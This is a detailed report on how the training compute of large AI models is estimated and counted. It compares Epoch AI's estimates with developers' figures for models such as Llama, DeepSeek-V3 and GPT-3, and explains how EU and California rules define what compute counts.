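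The other eight models are on the list without a figure. For example, Epoch AI included OpenAI's video generator Sora because it performed better than Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing power than Meta. Epoch AI had been stricter a year earlier. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and put another 86, whose compute was unknown but might exceed that level, in a separate table. They named Sora as a model that their main dataset had to leave out, but the 2025 count included it above a threshold 100 times higher, still without a figure.

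The total of 33 is now well out of date. Epoch AI's page still showed it after the database had grown from about 3,000 models in September 2025 to more than 3,700, and the newest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, came out in May 2025. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to Epoch AI's data, so any overall bias in those estimates would carry over into it.

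### Has anyone tested the ratings?

The ratings are well calibrated if about 90% of Confident estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, about 90% of Likely ones are within a factor of 10, and so on. The intervals are too narrow if far fewer estimates fall within them, and wider than necessary if nearly all do.

Testing the ratings would require models for which Epoch AI made its own estimate before the developer published a total. The data for this is partly public, since Epoch AI offers its whole database as a download that it updates daily. Anyone with old copies could look up what it recorded before a disclosure.

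Testing whether the Confident rating is well calibrated would take a fair number of models. If it is, 18 out of 20 Confident estimates would fall within a factor of 3 on average. Finding only 15 or fewer in that range would be good evidence that the interval is too narrow, because this would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. All 20 would fall in the range about 12% of the time, so that result wouldn't show that the interval is too wide.

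The Speculative rating is the hardest to test because it mostly applies to models whose developers publish little and rarely publish more later. One workaround is to hide the known compute of well-documented models and estimate it again, as Epoch AI did using test scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That error would fit comfortably within a Likely rating, but the exercise tested one method on a handful of models, not the ratings that staff give to the whole database.

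Other checks test different things. In its guide, Epoch AI asked reviewers to confirm that new values weren't "blatantly incorrect" and provided for occasional spot checks. These can catch a misplaced power of ten but not an interval that is too narrow. Morand and colleagues calculated chip-hours from the database in two ways, first from the number of chips and the training time, then from the compute figure and the chip's peak speed. The results were consistent if chips ran at about 27% of peak speed. But Epoch AI had calculated some of the compute figures from chips and time, so part of the agreement was built in.

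No one appears to have published a calibration test of the ratings, so the factors of 3, 10 and 31 are the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. For well-documented language models, a factor of 3 is probably too cautious, since operation counts and hardware estimates of the same model have differed by much less than that. For Speculative models, there is hardly any evidence on whether the factor is too wide or too narrow.

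## Why can two correct figures for the same model differ?

A developer's total and an outside estimate can both be correct and still differ by a factor of 3 or more, because people count different things. Some differences are in the arithmetic, such as whether to include the time that chips stand idle, and these usually change a figure by a factor of 2 to 4. Others are in which work is considered part of training the model, and these can change it by a factor of 20 or more.

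### Differences in the arithmetic

Two correct figures can differ because a fused multiply-add, the instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, can be counted as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts it as two, which gives six operations per parameter per token. Counting it as one gives three, and would put Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Because the factor is always 2, the difference is easy to recognise when a developer has published the model's parameter and token counts.

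The gap is larger when one figure measures the chip capacity that a developer reserved and the other measures the operations that the training performed. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the time and by each chip's peak speed, with no allowance for utilization. At the typical utilization of 30–50%, it is 2 to 3.3 times the operations performed. Some runs have lower utilization. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. It assumes even lower rates for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating text.

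Chips also do some work that a standard count leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operation count by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A developer would count this work if it measured operations on the chips, but not if it used the short formula.

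The number format affects estimates based on hardware but not operation counts, because Epoch AI gives operations the same weight whatever the length of the numbers. An H800 can reach 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 with 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong speed changes the estimate by a factor of 1.5. For older chips with specialised circuits, the uncertainty can reach a factor of 4, as in Epoch AI's estimate for MedBERT. If a developer switches to 8-bit numbers and a tracker keeps its assumption about utilization, the tracker's estimate per chip-hour rises by half, even if the model and data stay the same.

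When a training run goes wrong, the developer may restart from an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. Chip-hours can include the lost steps, but a count based on dataset size doesn't. The effect of restarts is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish how much work they lost. For Llama 3 70B, lost work could explain anything from none to all of the 1.6-fold gap between Epoch AI's two estimates.

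### Which work belongs to training?

Leaving post-training out of a compute figure used to make almost no difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for reasoning models that made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. Epoch AI illustrated the effect with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, which would raise post-training's share of the total from 1% to 9%.

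In a 2025 article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI wrote that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. OpenAI concentrated on this kind of post-training for GPT-5 and applied it to a smaller model than GPT-4.5. A figure that covers only pre-training therefore understates the training compute of newer reasoning models by more than that of older ones, and would be half the total for a model whose training used equal compute in both phases.

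Outsiders also find post-training harder to estimate. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Epoch AI calculated the main phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each question and training favours the better ones:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

This estimate is about a fifth of the pre-training compute. The last factor is eight because generating text with DeepSeek's design takes an unusually large number of operations. The number of steps and the length of the answers come from DeepSeek's R1 paper, but the 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question come from an earlier DeepSeek project. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, the estimate halves.

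R1's training figure also depends heavily on whether it includes the base model, the already trained model that a developer starts from. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature*. As The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out, this leaves out the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final run cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's own account. Including V3 multiplies the cost by 20. In FLOP, using Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning, the factor is about 6. Epoch AI had guessed that the work on top of V3 cost around $1 million, 3.4 times what DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI's database includes base models in a model's total and records fine-tuning in a separate column.

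The choice is less obvious for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro and has not published the training compute of either. Epoch AI estimates that Pro took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate is right and Flash's total includes its teacher's training, Flash is above the European threshold, however little compute its own training took. If the total excludes the teacher's training, Flash could be well below the threshold. Flash's test scores are a poor guide to its own training compute, because a student tends to perform better than other models trained with the same compute.

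A distilled model's compute figure depends on whether it includes the compute used by its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Adding BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total 34 times as large. A teacher also uses compute while the student learns, because it processes the training text to produce the outputs that the student imitates. This takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters as its student would use 20 operations for every six in the student's own training. Counting this work, even without the teacher's training, would make the student's total 4.3 times as large.

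Developers also use large models to write training text for smaller ones. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme share. Epoch AI leaves the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its totals. It considers it an open question whether to include the compute used to train the larger model.

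### DeepSeek-V3: what $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known dispute over the scope of a training figure. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip time and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 per H800-hour:

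| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek gave no total in FLOP, but its figures allow two calculations for pre-training:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

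2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,513 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed

Dividing the operations by the capacity gives a utilization of 23%, based on the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. With the 16-bit speed, utilization would be 35%. A tracker that had only the chip-hours and assumed 30% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 8-bit speed or 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit speed. Both estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the operation count.

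Epoch AI attributes the low utilization to the model's design. The experts for one token are mostly on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI calculated that if all this data went over the slow links between machines, sending it to the experts in the forward pass alone could take 11 days of a roughly 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the chips compute while they exchange data and by placing experts that are often used together close to each other.

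The calculation also tests whether DeepSeek understated its chip time, as some critics suspected. If the run had taken three times as many hours, the chips would have worked at less than 8% of their peak speed, which is hard to believe of a team that worked so hard on efficiency. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result using the general rule that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported number, and the paper's formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because the paper assumes cheaper computation.

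Others argued that the real cost was far higher. SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published the GPT-4 leak, put DeepSeek's server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. They called the "$6M" in the headlines wrong as a cost for the model because it left out research and the full cost of the hardware.

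Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different things. DeepSeek had stated that its $5.6 million total left out earlier research and experiments. The final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000. DeepSeek shares the 50,000 chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies also use them for trading and for serving customers. The $5.6 million therefore covers much less than the development of V3 and the experiments that led to it, and the $1.6 billion covers much more.

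### Companies' totals and models' totals

Developers rarely publish what they spend on experiments, but some companies' accounts allow a comparison. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, and did the same for OpenAI using an earlier Epoch AI estimate:

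| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

All R&D compute therefore cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek, its R&D compute for V3 would have cost about $25–58 million.

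These shares are uncertain because the final runs' costs come mostly from Epoch AI's estimates, converted into dollars using assumptions about utilization and rental prices. About 40% of MiniMax's training total is a guess for one video model, Hailuo 02. The gap is also probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because failed jobs and waiting times mean that chips do less useful work per hour during research than in a final run.

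Counting total development compute instead of only the final run can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But it thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A company's total capacity sets a looser limit on what its models can have used. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), this becomes the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million for the last figure. If capacity grew evenly during 2025, the average was about 1.1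 million, and at 30% utilization the year's output was:

1.1 million chips × 31.5 million seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D. That would be 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for ten training runs the size of Grok-3's. An estimate for a single OpenAI model could be wrong by a factor of 5 and still fall well within that total.

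Anthropic's accounts give more detail about money than about hardware. The prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracted that $2.38 billion and up to $640 million for free users, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The same calculation gives at least $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, cost only tens of millions of dollars to train.

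Readers can't use this gap to judge whether Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right, because the $1.2 billion also paid for experiments, other models and internal use. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its computing costs between these activities. It also doesn't say what share of its chips comes from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so outsiders can't reliably convert the dollars into FLOP.

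The accounts do allow a check of estimates for the whole company. From press reports, Epoch AI had put Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion. If the company spent $1.2 billion in the first half, it must have spent about 2.4 times as much in the second half to reach that total. That is plausible, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found a growth rate equivalent to doubling every six months. He also put spending for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole first half of that year. At that pace, comparing a company's spending with its models' compute can give a result that is off by a factor of 2 just because the periods don't match. Denain and Wu tried to avoid this by comparing spending with models released one quarter later.

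### What official rules count

Developers covered by the EU's AI Act can't freely choose which compute to count when they check whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), they should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, post-training and the training of any existing model whose parameters the developer used as a starting point or merged into the new one.

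Developers also have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes samples they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, they count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it, so generating the 100 samples would use more than three times as much compute as one pass of training on the ten.

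Several kinds of compute don't count:

- training a teacher model for distillation
- training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning
- experiments that only taught the researchers something, or that failed
- safety tests and other evaluations
- repeating parts of the forward pass to save memory

Google could therefore leave the training of Gemini 1.5 Pro out of the total for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The exclusions reduce the burden on developers but leave out work that improves a model. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind criticised compute rules for ignoring teacher models and reward models. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

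For models below the stricter tier, the Commission uses a narrower definition, counting only compute that directly changes the parameters. A model like phi-4 can therefore have two correct totals under the same law, one that includes the compute used to generate its synthetic data and one that doesn't.

Developers may use any method of estimation. The Commission describes two, the hardware-time method and operation counting, and treats operations in all number formats equally. Its short formula, six operations per parameter per token, implies that a fused multiply-add counts as two. Developers have to document their assumptions, and the estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within that margin. The margin is much stricter than the factor of 3 for Epoch AI's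 Confident rating, but developers can measure things that outsiders have to guess. The Commission's own examples assume 50% utilization. Runs like Meta's and Nvidia's reached 38–42%, so this assumption would overstate their compute by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's, which used about a fifth of V3's compute, would fall below that limit. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

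California's rule, in its 2025 law on the largest AI models (SB 53), is much shorter and applies above 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it sets no counting method or margin of error. A developer just below 10²⁶ FLOP that generated a lot of synthetic data could be over California's limit if its compute were counted the European way, but under it on a narrow reading of the state's own law. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models it covers.

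### The causes by size

| Cause | Typical factor | Which figure is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | 2 | the one that counts it as two operations |
| Capacity or operations performed | 2–3, about 4 for DeepSeek-V3 | the one based on reserved capacity |
| Number format | 1.5, up to 4 on older chips | the hardware estimate that assumes the faster format |
| Restarts and failed steps | 1 to about 1.6 | the one based on chip-hours |
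| Repeated forward passes | up to 1.3 | the one measured on the chips |
| Post-training | 1.01 for most models before late 2024, about 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1 | the one that includes it |
| Base model | 6–20 for DeepSeek-R1 | the one that includes it |
| Training of a distillation teacher | 34 for DistilBERT | the one that includes it |
| Synthetic data | up to about 1.25 (phi-4) | the one that includes its generation |
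| All R&D compute or final run | 4–10, in dollars | the one for all R&D |

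## How closely do the figures agree for models whose training was documented?

When a developer publishes both a total and its inputs, the operation count calculated from those inputs usually matches the total to within 1 or 2%. Most developers seem to use the same formula as the trackers, so these matches are weak evidence that the totals are accurate. Comparing the operation count with the developer's chip-hours is a stricter test, because a log of chip time doesn't depend on a token count. For nine of Meta's Llama models, a tracker that estimated compute from chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have got between 0.9 and 2.6 times the operation count.

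### Stated totals

Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operation count is 3.79 × 10²⁵. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each and extrapolated from the results to find the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and they settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. The published total is therefore probably the planned budget, which Meta kept to, rather than a measurement taken on the chips.

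Three older totals allow the same comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operation count (FLOP) | Developer's total (FLOP) | Signed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 0.80 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |

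Gopher is the exception, with a total 1.25 times the count. Repeated forward passes could explain this.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives another figure for Gopher, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, which is exactly 6 × 280 billion parameters × 325 billion tokens. Its totals for the largest versions of LaMDA and Chinchilla are also six times parameters times tokens. Comparing an outside estimate with these totals would therefore mean comparing two operation counts.

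### The operations that the short formula leaves out

The six-operations rule ignores the extra work in the attention layers. The usual definition of utilization, from Google's PaLM paper, includes it:

extra operations per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and sequence length is the number of tokens it processes together. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The extra work is 2.0 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which adds 8% to the 2.43 × 10¹² from the short formula.

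NVIDIA's instructions for benchmarking its chips on the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 6.5 FLOP per parameter per token. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, this comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% more than Meta's total.

Attention also explains the small gap between Epoch AI's two estimates for Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from counting and 1.9 × 10²⁵ from hardware. Epoch AI's hardware estimate assumed that Nvidia used all 6,144 chips throughout. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia built up to that number in stages:

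| Chips | Tokens | Seconds per batch | Utilization | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 200 billion | 10.3 | 42.4% | 0.28 million |
| 3,072 | 200 billion | 10.3 | 42.3% | 0.28 million |
| 6,144 | 7.6 trillion | 8.0 | 41.0% | 11.0 million |

The last column follows from the others and the batch sizes. Multiplying each stage's chip-hours by peak speed and utilization gives 1.69 × 10²⁵ FLOP for these 8 trillion tokens, compared with 1.63 × 10²⁵ from the short formula. The hardware figure is 3.5% higher. For a model with Nemotron's 96 layers, a width of 18,432 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 4.3%, which accounts for the whole gap. (Nvidia trained on another trillion tokens after these three stages, for which the report gives no batch times.)

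### Counts against chip-hours

Meta's chip-hours make a better test than Nvidia's published utilization, which is itself calculated from an operation count. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports chip-hours for four model sizes, all trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Meta published them for later releases too. The table shows the utilization at which the hardware-time method would agree with the short formula, and the signed ratio for a tracker that assumed 40% utilization.

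| Model | Chip-hours | Operation count (FLOP) | Utilization needed to match | Ratio at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.18 million (A100) | 8.4 × 10²² | 41% | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 million (A100) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 38% | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 34B | 1.04 million (A100) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 35% | 1.14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.72 million (A100) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 43% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3 million (H100) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16% | 2.57 |
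| Llama 3 70B | 6.4 million (H100) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 28% | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million (H100) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million (H100) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 1.51 |

The figures agree most closely for the Llama 2 models. The exact chip-hours Meta gives for each of the four sizes equal a whole number of hours on 1,024 chips (180, 360, 1,014 and 1,680), so they probably cover all the time Meta reserved, including any time the chips were idle.

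Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and its paper gives a measured utilization of 41% for the main stage of training. Together these imply 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.19 times the stated total. About half of the excess is computation for attention, which the stated total leaves out. The other half, a factor of 1.09, is chip time that didn't go into useful training. Meta's log of the run lists more than 400 interruptions, over half of them caused by faulty chips or chip memory.

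Llama 3 70B is the clearest disagreement in Epoch AI's notes, with a hardware estimate 1.56 times the count. The two figures would match if the chips had run at 28% of peak speed instead of the 43% that Epoch AI assumed. Including attention adds 15% to the count for a model of this shape, which raises the utilization needed to 32% and leaves a gap of a factor of 1.35. Extra training data could explain that whole gap only if Meta had trained on about 20 trillion tokens, but Meta reported "15T+" for Llama 3 and the Llama 3 paper describes the dataset as about 15 trillion. More likely, about a quarter of the 6.4 million chip-hours went to restarts, idle chips or other work.

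Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴, for Llama 3 70B, but hasn't used it consistently. It took the operation count, 6.3 × 10²⁴, as the true value when testing its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores. It also lists 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Hermes 2 Theta, which another developer made by training Llama 3 70B further, so the derived model has less recorded compute than the original.

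Llama 3 8B has an even larger gap, although Epoch AI's notes give only the value from the count. Including attention raises the count by 27% for this small model. The utilization needed to match the chip-hours then rises from 16% to 20%, still less than half of what Meta achieved on its largest model. If Meta had published only the chip-hours, a tracker's estimate would probably have been two to three times too high.

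### Llama 4 and gpt-oss

For the two Llama 4 models, which Meta released in 2025, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives Meta's chip-hours and approximate token counts of 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. It notes that utilization varied during training and that models which also learn from images need some compute that a token count doesn't capture. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). Together, these figures imply utilization of 23–26%, close to the 23% that DeepSeek-V3 reached on 8-bit peak speed. Trackers that assume 40% utilization for such models would estimate 1.5 to 1.75 times the compute calculated from the token counts. Assuming 30% would reduce the ratios to 1.3 for Scout and 1.1 for Maverick.

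Meta also distilled Maverick from a much larger teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters. Running the teacher over all 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Maverick's 2.38 million GPU-hours could have supplied only 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. Meta must have either left most of the teacher's compute out of Maverick's GPU-hours or used the teacher on only part of the text.

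OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, reports 2.1 million H100-hours of training but says only that the training data ran to trillions of tokens. At 30–50% utilization, that chip time amounts to 2.2 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so under the short formula this much compute would correspond to 73 to 122 trillion tokens. The largest token count among the models here is Scout's 40 trillion. If gpt-oss-120b had trained on that many tokens, its chips would have run at 16% of peak speed.

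Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason through a problem before answering, and a total for the whole run would include the time the chips spent generating practice answers. A hardware estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more might then exceed the number of operations performed, but a count based only on the pre-training text would be too low.

### Which tokens to count

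A compute estimate based on a model's published parameter and token counts can still be wrong if a tracker misreads one of them. 01.AI, a Chinese developer, wrote that it "used approximately 3T tokens" for its model Yi-34B. Epoch AI took this to mean 3 trillion tokens of training and recorded 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but noted that the sentence could also describe the size of the dataset. If it does, and 01.AI trained on the dataset twice, the figure would double.

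DeepSeek-V2.5 combined two earlier models, one trained on 8.2 trillion tokens and the other on 10.2 trillion. The first 4.2 trillion were common to both. Epoch AI counted this shared part once, which gives 14.2 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting it twice would have given 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A similar choice arises with Solar Open 2, which the Korean company Upstage released in July 2026. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage filtered a pool of 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion. With 15 billion active parameters, training on 10 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and a tracker that used the 20 trillion figure would record twice as much. Upstage also started from the parameters of its previous model, Solar Open 1, keeping 5.69 billion of them. Under the European rules, the compute used to train Solar Open 1 would count towards the total, although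 most of the new model was trained from scratch.

In some mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters varies from token to token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, depending on the token's importance. Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens, so its calculated training compute ranges from 2.2 to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

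Training on very long texts adds little to these counts because developers do it only in a short phase at the end. For Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), that phase covered 33 billion tokens, nearly all in sequences of about a million tokens, whereas ordinary pre-training covers trillions of tokens.

### Recent models with and without a figure

Epoch AI's database lists Meituan's next large model, LongCat-2.0, at 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an August list of changes between two copies of the data in Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026). That is 6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens. Both inputs are rounded, since Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives "~48 billion" active parameters and "more than 35 trillion" tokens. The estimate is 0.8% above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but with 47.5 billion active parameters and exactly 35 trillion tokens the model would be just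 below it.

Outsiders can't properly check the figure against hardware, because Meituan has named neither the type nor the number of the Chinese chips it used. xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that a count of about 50,000 cards comes from Chinese press reports and guesswork. Meituan says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least 2 million, each chip averaged no more than 58 teraFLOP/s, whereas Meta's H100s averaged about 400 in the main stage of Llama 3.1 405B's training. Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy, so repeated steps can't explain the difference. The chips may have been much slower or less busy, or the accelerator-days may include other work.

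*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for multilingual models, also includes outside counts of training operations for more than a dozen open models, made independently of Epoch AI. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, it gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 17 trillion tokens. These counts also rely on the developers' own token numbers.

Epoch AI's August data has no compute value or token count for two other large models of 2026, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters) and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2.4 trillion). The entry for a third, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, also lacked both figures, and it disappeared from the data between 19 and 30 August.

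The name of the Qwen model gives one of the two numbers needed to estimate its training compute, since "A95B" is the usual notation for 95 billion active parameters. At that size, training on 17.5 trillion tokens would be enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *UberWeb*, Alibaba trained even the smaller Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.8, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI left the field blank, though it used a guess for GLM-4's parameter count.

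### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The largest documented error in an outside estimate concerns emissions, but most of it came from misestimating compute. In 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the carbon footprint of several language models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their highest figure, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, was for the neural architecture search that Google used to produce a model called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find one that works well.

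Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and her co-authors knew that an ordinary full-size model needed 300,000 steps, or 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips:

979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours on eight P100s

They then converted the hours into electricity, and the electricity into emissions using the American average.

Google's own account came two years later, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues. They put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, so the outside estimate was 88 times the actual figure. They attributed a factor of 18.7 to a misunderstanding about the search. Google had tested the candidates as small stand-in models, which took far less computation per step than full-size models. The estimate would have been 18.7 times too high even for an organisation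 with P100s and an average data centre.

The other factor, about 4.7, came from Google's data centre and chips. Strubell and her co-authors assumed that a data centre uses 1.58 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the chips, while Google's used about 1.1, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Most of the remaining 3.3 came from Google's own chips, which used less electricity than P100s for the same work. The local power grid made almost no difference, because its emissions were close to the American average.

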